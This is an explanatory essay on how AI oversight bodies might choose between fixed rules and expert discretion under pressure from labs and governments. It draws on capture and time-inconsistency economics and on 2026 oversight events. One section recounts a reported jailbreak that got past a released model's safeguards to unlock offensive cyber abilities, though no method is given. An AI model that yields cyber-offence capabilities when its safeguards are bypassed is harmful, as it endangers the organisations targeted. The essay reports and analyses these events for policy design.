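# Fixed Rules or Expert Discretion for AI Oversight Bodies Under Pressure from Labs and Governments

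## What AI overseers decide, and what rules and discretion mean

Several governments and a handful of independent organisations now check the companies that build the most capable AI systems. An *overseer* is any outside body that does this, such as a government agency, a standards board or an independent evaluator. The companies are *labs*, and *frontier models* are AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Every overseer has to settle how much to decide in advance. It can publish simple rules and follow them, or it can let its experts judge each case. Lawyers and economists have argued over that choice for decades in other fields, and it matters most when a lab or a minister badly wants a particular answer.

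### One failed test, two overseers

In a hypothetical case, the overseer's testers finish a dangerous-capability test a week before a lab plans to release a model. This kind of test measures how far a model can get with something harmful, in this case breaking into a company's network without human help. The model completes thirteen of the twenty tasks.

Suppose the overseer published a rule last spring under which a lab may not release a model that completes ten or more tasks until new safeguards bring the count below ten on a retest. The observable fact that activates a rule is its *trigger*, and the resulting temporary stop on training, internal use or release is a *hold*. If the score is ten or more, the head of testing sends a standard letter blocking the release. The lab can ask for a recount, but it gains nothing by arguing that the model is safe anyway or that a competitor is about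 to launch, because the head of testing has no authority to act on either point.

If a board of seven experts receives the same score, the lab's engineers might tell them that four of the thirteen tasks had a flaw in the test environment, and that a filter in the finished product will block most requests of this kind. One member might think the filter is weak. Another, who has read the transcripts, might worry less about the score than about how the model reached it. Someone from the ministry might call to ask about timing. The board could impose a hold, allow release to a few hundred vetted customers, or ask for ten more days of testing, and nobody outside can know which until it meets.

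Either overseer can get this wrong. If the four tasks really were broken, the true count is nine, and the rule has stopped a launch that its drafters would have allowed. If the drafters included an exception for broken tasks, someone has to judge whether these four qualify, so the rule still depends on judgement. The board can use everything it hears, but the lab can also talk it out of a hold it should have imposed. Which error is worse depends on how good the board's judgement is and how much pressure others put on it.

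### From rule to discretion

A *rule* is fixed in advance and ties a consequence to an observable fact, leaving little to judge. *Discretion* is the authority to decide each case on its merits when it arises. Most workable designs fall somewhere between the two. In this middle ground, usually called *constrained discretion*, experts use their judgment within fixed goals and limits and must explain their decisions. One common limit is a *floor*, a minimum strictness that the overseer may exceed.

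*Precommitment* means giving up a later choice now, in a way that is hard to undo. It is different from having a rule, though people often confuse the two. An overseer that can rewrite its ten-task rule at any time has a rule but almost no precommitment. A board whose charter requires it to publish its vote within five days has precommitted to publishing, even though no rule dictates how it votes. The strength of a precommitment depends on who could change the arrangement, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so.

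The thirteen-task result comes out differently at different points on the scale:

| Arrangement | What follows from the score | Who could prevent the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule written into a statute | The hold begins at once | The legislature, by amending the law |
| The overseer's own rule, which it can change only with ninety days' notice | The hold begins at once | Nobody in time for this launch |
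| Presumption in favour of a hold | The hold begins unless the board votes it down and publishes reasons | A majority of the board, in public |
| Constrained discretion | The board decides within five days and explains; as a floor, it may not allow release without extra safeguards | The board, down to the floor |
| Full discretion | The board decides when and as it likes | The board, or anyone who can persuade it |

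Further down the table, the overseer can use more of what it knows about the case, but more people have a reason to lobby it. The main reason a sensible body might move up the table, toward fixed rules, is what economists call time inconsistency. A threat that was worth making in spring can be no longer worth carrying out in autumn, once the lab has built the model and scheduled the launch.

### What rules and standards cost

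Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and *standards*. A standard in this legal sense, as opposed to a technical standard, is a broad command whose content somebody works out later. For example, "Do not release a model that completes ten of these twenty tasks" is a rule, while "Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" is a standard, because whoever applies it has discretion to decide which risks are unreasonable.

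Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave the economic analysis that later writers start from. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator sets the content of a standard afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to do the research and drafting up front. Standards cost more to use because everyone subject to one has to work out what it will require, and the adjudicator then has to work it out again for past conduct.

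A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let a rule cost *W*ᵣ to write and *a*ᵣ to apply each time, and a standard *W*ₛ and *a*ₛ. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases passes

(*W*ᵣ − *W*ₛ) / (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ).

Suppose the ten-task rule takes 2,000 expert hours to write and 20 to apply, while the unreasonable-risk standard takes 200 to write and 320 to apply, counting both the lab's hours and the overseer's. The rule takes 1,800 more hours to write but saves 300 each time it is applied, so it breaks even at six cases. Five labs that each release three major models a year would reach six cases in about five months. An incident of a kind nobody has seen before might happen only once, so drafting a detailed rule for it beforehand would probably be wasted work, if it were possible at all.

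A rule for AI, however, may not stay useful for long. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, summer 2026) that frontier assessment has no settled science and that benchmarks saturate, so that models reach the top of the scale and the test no longer distinguishes them. If the twenty-task test becomes outdated after four months, the overseer sees only five cases before it has to pay for drafting again. On these figures, the rule never saves enough to cover the cost of drafting it. The figures are invented, but the result does depend on how long a rule lasts, so anyone who favors rules on cost grounds has to say how often they will need rewriting.

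Kaplow's other point concerns behaviour. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. A lab that learns of the ten-task limit in spring can spend the summer building safeguards to meet it. A lab that faces "unreasonable risk" has to guess what seven people will think in October. (It can also aim for exactly nine tasks, which is a headache for whoever drafts the rule.)

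Kaplow (1992) and the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) usefully separate a command's detail, or how finely it distinguishes one case from another, from its timing, or when somebody supplies those distinctions. The complaint that rules are crude is mostly about detail. An overseer could set the limit at ten tasks for a model that stays on the lab's own servers and at six for one that anybody can download. That would still be a rule, though a longer one that takes more work to write and read.

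Kaplow's two effects would favour rules in some places and standards in others even if every expert were immune to pressure. Pressure from labs and governments is a further consideration, and it can decide the choice when rules and standards have similar costs.

### Nine kinds of decision

An AI overseer makes many decisions besides the familiar one of stopping a launch, and it can bind itself to fixed rules on some while keeping discretion over the rest. Two documents from November 2026 give examples. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, several of which are decisions that nobody in the country has legal authority to make. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, covers the choices California faces in putting its frontier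 AI law into practice.

1. Whom to cover. Somebody has to say which companies and which models fall under the regime, often through a threshold in the statute. Ziosi treats this as one of California's early choices that will shape its handling of risk for years.
2. What access to demand. The least is a connection through which testers can query the finished model. The most includes source code, and versions that the lab uses internally and has not released.
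3. When to test. Tests can come during training, before the lab's own staff start using the model, before release or afterwards. The date also fixes how long the testers get.
4. How to read the evidence. Test results carry uncertainty, which evaluators often leave unreported. The overseer has to decide what counts as a failure and how far to trust the lab's own results.
5. Whether to impose a hold.
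6. When to lift it, and what the lab has to show first. For an open-weight model, whose inner parameters the lab publishes for anyone to copy, lifting a hold on release is final, since nobody can call the copies back. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases.
7. How to respond to an incident. Some reports need an investigator the same night and others need only filing. Ziosi puts this sorting, or triage, among the choices California has to make at the start.
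8. Whom to exempt. A lab might ask to skip a test so that it can ship an urgent security fix.
9. When to change the rules, including the eight kinds of choice above.

These decisions depend on each other. A strict rule about holds does little if the lab can bargain over access, because testers can't fail a model they haven't seen. A trigger set at ten tasks is only as firm as the overseer's practice on what counts as completing a task. Someone who wants a softer outcome will try to influence whichever decision is still open.

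In the Commons committee's view, the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and experts should inform that decision. On that view, elected politicians decide how much danger is too much, and the overseer judges only whether a given model exceeds that level.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

Most existing overseers can't compel companies to do anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, according to the description accompanying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies share those models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Commons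 committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that labs will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a lab disagree about whether a model is safe.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also works by agreement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, alongside renegotiated deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June the president asked labs by executive order to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government has no authority to approve or block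 a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised a testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are following rules or using discretion.

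The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to investigate and enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can request documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). If those don't suffice, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, it may evaluate the model itself and ask for access up to and including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can go further and ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access (Christoph,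 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

Yet the strongest legal powers over frontier models in this group are almost entirely discretionary. Under Article 93, the Commission "may" act "where necessary and appropriate", and no test score triggers action automatically. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter, or decline. Before the powers took effect, Christoph thought the AI Office's early choices would determine how seriously labs took it, starting with whether it sent routine requests to everyone or waited for something to go wrong. A Commission official promised "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, three weeks after the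 powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That looks closer to the routine option, though requesting documents is the mildest of the available powers.

American states fall in between. Under California's SB 53, labs design their own risk practices and must disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency is so far only a recommendation, one of those California's governor released in November, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor-elect has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

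Private evaluators, including those who work inside labs, depend on contracts. In summer 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that companies usually grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. They were commenting on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that would review models for up to thirty days before release. Labs would take part voluntarily at first, and review would become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

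So in London or Washington today, the hold in the invented case would be a request, whether the overseer reached it by rule or by discretion. An overseer without legal force can still set binding rules for its own conduct. It could promise to publish every failed test within seven days, as long as it never signs an agreement with a lab that forbids publication.

### Why central banks are the usual comparison

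Central banks have faced this design problem for longer than almost any other institution, and their experience is documented. They set interest rates, which governments tend to have strong views about near an election, and their decisions work partly through what people expect them to do next. From the 1970s onwards, economists argued over whether a central bank should bind itself to a rule or use its judgement, and different countries tried different answers. The phrase "constrained discretion" comes from that debate and describes banks that commit to a published inflation target but choose for themselves how to reach it. Central banks have one advantage that an AI overseer lacks, which is that statisticians publish the inflation rate every month or so and anyone can look up how far the bank missed its target.

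## Finding out how labs and governments can press on the overseer

An AI overseer has no published measure comparable to a central bank's inflation target, so outsiders may not notice when it gives in to pressure. Its designer has to work out beforehand who will apply pressure, what leverage they will use, and which decision they will try to influence.

### Drawing up the list

A designer can go through the overseer's decisions one at a time, from whom to cover to when to change the rules. For each decision, the designer writes down who gains from a lenient answer and who gains from a harsh one, with a rough sum of money or a political prize beside each name. Next comes what each party can give the overseer or its staff, and what it can take away. The last column records where the offer or threat would reach somebody able to act on it. For the lab whose model completed thirteen of the twenty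 tasks, the list might start like this:

| Who | Wants | Can offer or withhold | Where it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab with a launch scheduled | Leniency | Access to unreleased models, technical help, jobs, a lawsuit | What testers may see; how they count the disputed tasks |
| A rival lab | Harshness towards this lab, leniency towards itself | Evidence of flaws, a word with ministers | Imposing and lifting the hold |
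| Investors | Usually leniency | Campaign money | Exemptions; changes to the rules |
| A minister worried about growth or foreign competition | Leniency | Budget, appointments, permission to publish | Timing of tests; changes to the rules |
| Security officials | Usually harshness | Secret evidence, legal powers the overseer lacks | Holds, sometimes over the overseer's head |
| People whom a cyberattack would hurt | Harshness, if they knew | Votes, some years later | Almost nowhere |

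Harshness belongs on the list because a needless hold can also be a favour to someone. It might give a rival three months to catch up, or let a minister get even with a company that has embarrassed the government.

It also helps to ask who would notice each kind of pressure. A lab that gives testers five days instead of fifteen may change the result more than a minister who cuts the testing budget by a third, but the lab's decision leaves hardly any public trace, while the budget cut does leave one.

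### Why overseers give way

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why the last row of such a table is so weak. A decision that favours an industry brings each firm a large gain and costs each member of the public a little. The firms are few and can organise, while a voter would spend more on finding out about the decision than they lose from it. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly serves them. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

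Stigler thought that firms often want protection from new competitors more than they want freedom from rules. That helps explain why a lab might lobby for stricter oversight. A large lab can easily afford a compliance department that a start-up may not be able to pay for.

Stigler said less about what happens inside the regulator, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled in 1991 in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, a legislature pays a firm whose costs it can't see, and a low-cost firm earns extra profit if the legislature doesn't know its costs are low. A regulator may or may not discover the true costs. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds, because the legislature can't tell whether it found anything, and a low-cost firm is willing to pay it to keep quiet.

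The same reasoning carries over to a failed safety test. Let *S* be what the lab saves if an official buries the result, and let *k* be what a dollar of the lab's favours is worth to that official. *R* is what the official gains by reporting honestly, in pay, reputation or escape from punishment. Honest reporting is safe only when

*R* ≥ *kS*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month hold would cost the lab $400 million and that *k* is five cents, because a job offer two years from now is an inefficient way to pay someone. The lab can then make silence worth up to $20 million to the official, which is more than any public salary. If a first failure brings only a two-week hold that costs $60 million, silence is worth at most $3 million. A ban on hiring the overseer's staff that cuts *k* to one cent lowers that to $600,000. Laffont and Tirole found that the legislature's best response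 includes lowering *S*, so that less depends on what the regulator reports. In their setting, this weakened the firm's incentive to cut costs. A shorter hold also has a drawback, since it leaves less time to fix a dangerous model.

A rule by itself doesn't lower the stakes, and a crude one can raise them. If ten completed tasks trigger an automatic three-month hold, the whole $400 million may depend on whether one tester marks one run as complete. Anyone trying to buy the outcome would then have reason to bribe the tester rather than the board. The overseer could make the consequences rise gradually with the score, or publish every count as it comes in so that nobody has valuable inside information to sell.

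Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. This gives the lab under test more power than its rivals, because the lab benefits when a bad result stays hidden. A rival that wants a hold needs the bad result to be reported, and an honest overseer would report it anyway.

Overseers can also lean towards an industry without any bargain. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, covers the "revolving door" of staff moving between regulators and firms. An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a future employer, or may work hard to become an expert and show that expertise by being tough. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2014 volume edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, arguing that regulators side more readily with people they identify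 with, look up to or know socially.

Depending on the lab's expertise makes this worse. In the thirteen-task case, the lab's engineers may be the only people who understand the test environment well enough to say whether four tasks were broken. They might be right, but an overseer with nobody able to check their judgment will tend to believe them either way.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applied the point to outside evaluators who work at desks inside Anthropic. Karpf reported seeing entry-level jobs there advertised at around $400,000. Karpf argued that the field is so small that evaluators and lab staff already move in the same social circles, and that an evaluator with the same skills on a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one of those jobs. The arrangement is too new to confirm or refute this forecast, but a designer can at least look up the pay.

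### Lobbyists, elections and job moves

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early attempt to find out which channels of influence matter in AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means shaping what problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named academic capture, and nine named information management. Seven named media capture, and seven named cultural capture through status. Most worried that capture would leave rules weak or missing. The counts reflect expert opinion, and the interviews took place before Washington began holding up releases.

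Two years later Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for evidence of the conduct itself. They drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025. The events were the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common types were narratives, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

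The method finds only conduct that journalists wrote about, so it misses whatever stayed private. Designers also can't use it to learn how often the conduct worked, because a reported case didn't necessarily change a decision. A company that complains about red tape may believe what it says, and may be right about a particular rule.

Lobbying is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million lobbying the federal government, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that these six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and AI safety standards were among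 its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The largest companies also lobby on many issues unrelated to frontier models, so only part of this spending bears on an overseer.

Election spending is larger, and much of it failed. Super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend without limit, put $250 million of crypto and AI money into the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in races close enough for money to matter, most of it backed losing candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two leading AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost.

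Money linked to AI labs went to both sides of that fight. The network Leading the Future got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Anthropic gave $40 million to the rival Public First Action, which wants more regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Nobody knows whether Bores lost because of the spending. But legislators set an overseer's powers and budget, and anyone drafting the next AI bill can see how much money one primary attracted.

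There are known cases of people moving from public service to AI labs, but few overall counts. Anthropic has hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who helped lead the state's expert report on frontier AI, as its first chief global affairs officer. Such a move shows people still in public service what jobs they may be offered later, though it isn't evidence about anyone's past conduct.

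### The government's hold over its own overseer

Governments can do things to an overseer that no lab can, such as choosing its head or telling it to stop publishing. American officials did both to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in the spring and summer of 2026.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. An official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The Washington Post, in a report repeated by MeriTalk, said the reason was that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The White House may have wanted to keep recent lab employees out of the overseer, or it may have been hostile to one company. A published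 rule against appointing recent lab employees would also have excluded Burns, without leaving the motive in doubt. Fall resigned in July, leaving CAISI with an acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the president's new executive order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Three weeks later, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House to ask that publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The pause was a serious loss for CAISI, which can't compel labs to do anything and has little besides publication to influence them.

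### Fable 5 and Sol, June and July 2026

The clearest case so far of a government being harsh with a lab came the same month. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few trusted organisations, and Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block those abilities, to the public. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

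On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers described a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived imposing export controls, which are legal limits on what may go to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

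Officials had a security case for the controls. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico report that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. In FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and the other companies had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full cyber abilities. Several sources added that Anthropic had known this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos. IAPP quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos as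 too dangerous for broad release. An official who believes that hostile states can use a dangerous tool would find it hard to defend waiting a month for a procedure.

Anthropic disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. A later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that in one case the researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also denied having refused to fix anything. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding.

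The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious use, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could still reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company fell short.

By then OpenAI was under restrictions too. Two White House offices had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent in customers' names and the government responded with feedback. The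 preview began on 26 June, and the administration approved a general release on 9 July.

Both labs called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The public record on OpenAI is milder. The company agreed to the preview voluntarily, though it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which government testers raised problems and OpenAI made "many" changes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026), so some of the pressure evidently produced fixes.

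The Commerce Department's leadership, not CAISI, imposed the controls on Anthropic, with the Treasury and the White House closely involved. It used a law that wasn't written for recalling AI models. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. A designer who listed only the overseer's own decisions would have missed the most important decision that month.

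Five weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the pressure had shifted towards leniency. The Chinese lab Moonshot unveiled a model that rivalled the leading American ones, AI shares fell, and officials sped up work to give the industry more clarity, including a proposal for an industry-backed regulator. David Sacks, an adviser to the president who had supported the June controls, now complained of America "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models. An overseer that followed the government's position would have been strict in June and lenient in July, regardless of its test results.

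### When "capture" is only a label

Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules to hold back its competitors. Birhane and colleagues use "capture" for companies that argue against rules. If campaigns for and against regulation both count as capture, the sceptic has a fair point that the word may mean only that the wrong side won.

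Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To show capture, an accuser has to state what the public interest required, in terms that somebody could dispute. The accuser then has to show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry deliberately did something that could plausibly have caused the move. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Weak capture is a reason to repair an overseer, while strong capture may be a reason to abolish or replace it.

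Neither lobbying totals nor a former lab employee on the staff meets any of these conditions alone. For the seven-member board in the thirteen-task case, better evidence would include the testers' recommendation, dated and filed before anyone from the lab or the ministry called, then a log of those calls, and then the decision and the reasons for it. One reversal after a call proves little, because the four tasks may have been broken. If the board repeatedly reverses its testers in the same direction after calls, without new technical evidence, the accusation becomes hard to rebut. The later statistical checks depend on someone having kept these records from the start.

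Political pressure needs a similar test. The obvious one is to compare labs and see whether a company in favour got gentler treatment on the same finding. Anthropic had reason to suspect punishment. In February the president had ordered agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's restrictions two weeks later weaken the case that the government was only retaliating, although the government only requested them, whereas it had given Anthropic an order. An administration official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos, which would explain why officials left weaker models alone even if those models could find the same flaws. The text of the order and the official reasons for it could help settle the matter, but the government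 had published neither when Just Security examined the case.

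## Checking whether a promise will still be worth keeping

An oversight body may break a promise even if no lab or government has pressured it. Carrying out a threat it made sincerely can later look harmful to the public, a problem known as time inconsistency. More principled staff wouldn't fix this, so designers have to check for it separately from outside pressure.

### Houses on a flood plain

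*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains the problem with the example of a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never build them, and if people believed it, they would live somewhere else. But people can work out that the government will protect a town once it exists, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The government makes no mistake at any point, because protecting the houses is the right decision once they are there.

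Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if the policymaker does what is best in each period, taking everything already done as given, and will choose the same way in every later period. Let *x*₁ be what people do today and *g*₂ what the government does tomorrow. People choose *x*₁ partly by guessing *g*₂, but by the time the government chooses *g*₂, *x*₁ is in the past, so the government ignores the connection. Choosing period by period therefore gives the best result only if *g*₂ has no influence on *x*₁, or if changing *x*₁ would make no difference to society, either directly or through what people do later.

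An overseer can check its own threats against those two conditions by asking whether a lab decides anything early because of what it expects the overseer to do later, and whether that early decision matters. Both answers are probably yes for the amount of safety work that goes into a training run. The overseer can decide trivial matters, such as the formatting of a compliance form, as they come up.

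Milton Friedman had already argued that policymakers should follow rules because they know too little about when and how strongly their actions take effect. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker knows all that and takes the whole future into account, but nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker care how expectations of tomorrow's decision affect people today. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even without a conflict of interest, when every household wants the same things.

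### Inflation without the boom

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the argument to central banks. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981), a bank with discretion produces too much inflation, and a rule that commits it in advance improves the outcome. A common form of the model needs only two equations. Let *p* be inflation, *p*ᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and *y* the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. Only surprise inflation raises output:

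*y* = *a*(*p* − *p*ᵉ)

The bank dislikes inflation. It would also like output to be *k* above normal, because taxes and other distortions keep normal output too low. Its loss is

½*p*² + ½*L*(*y* − *k*)²

where *L* is the weight it puts on output. The bank chooses *p* after people have settled their wages, so it treats *p*ᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation adds *p* to the loss through the first term and takes off *La*(*k* − *y*) through the second. The bank stops where the two are equal, at *p* = *La*(*k* − *y*). But the public can do this calculation too. It expects exactly the inflation that the bank will choose, so there is no surprise, *y* is zero, and

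*p* = *Lak*.

The bank ends up with the inflation and none of the extra output. With *a* = 1, *L* = 0.5 and *k* = 2, the possible outcomes are:

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Zero-inflation rule, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Zero-inflation promise, believed and then broken | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The bottom row shows why a bare promise of zero inflation doesn't work. If people trusted the bank, it could do better by breaking the promise, and people who know that won't trust it.

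### A lab that expects the overseer to give way

A similar calculation works for a frontier model. In this invented case, the overseer is honest and uncaptured. A lab can spend 10 on safety before it trains a model. The finished model will provide 50 in public benefits, but it will also cause expected harm of 40 if the lab skipped the safety work, or 5 if the lab did it. Releasing the model earns the lab 30 from its customers, a transfer that adds nothing to the total. The lab bears none of the harm.

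The overseer announces that it will block any model whose developer skipped the work, but the lab skips it anyway. Once the model is finished, blocking it gives the public nothing, while releasing it gives the public 50 − 40 = 10, so an honest overseer allows the release. The lab expected this, which is why it skipped the work and kept its 10.

If the lab had believed the threat, it would have done the safety work, because earning 30 and spending 10 is better than having no product. The public would then have got 50 − 5 = 45, or 35 after subtracting the cost of the work. The overseer's reasonable decision in autumn has left society worse off by 25.

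The lab will do the work even if it isn't certain of a block, as long as it thinks the chance is above one third. If it puts the chance at *q*, skipping the work earns it 30(1 − *q*) on average, while doing the work always earns it 20.

With the other figures held fixed, the overseer needs a way to bind itself only when skipping the work leads to expected harm between 15 and 50. Below 15, the work isn't worth doing. Above 50, the overseer would want to block the model even without having promised to, and the lab would know it. So an honest, well-informed overseer's threats are least believable against models that are useful and moderately dangerous, rather than the most dangerous ones.

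Whether the overseer will keep its promise also depends on whether the lab can do the safety work late. Suppose the lab can add the safeguards to the finished model for the same 10, during a hold that loses the public *D* in delayed benefits. The overseer then compares 35 − *D* with the 10 from immediate release, and imposes the hold whenever *D* is below 25. A lab can often fit an output filter in a few weeks, so a threat to hold a model until it has one is believable without any special commitment mechanism. The threat may be less believable for work that has to happen during training, because doing it late may mean training the model again.

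### Bias and plain error

An overseer might let a dangerous model through for reasons other than time inconsistency. The textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Conducted by Rule or by Discretion* (Macmillan) separates it from incompetence and from opportunism, or serving one's own ends at the public's expense. For an AI overseer, incompetence corresponds to error and opportunism to bias.

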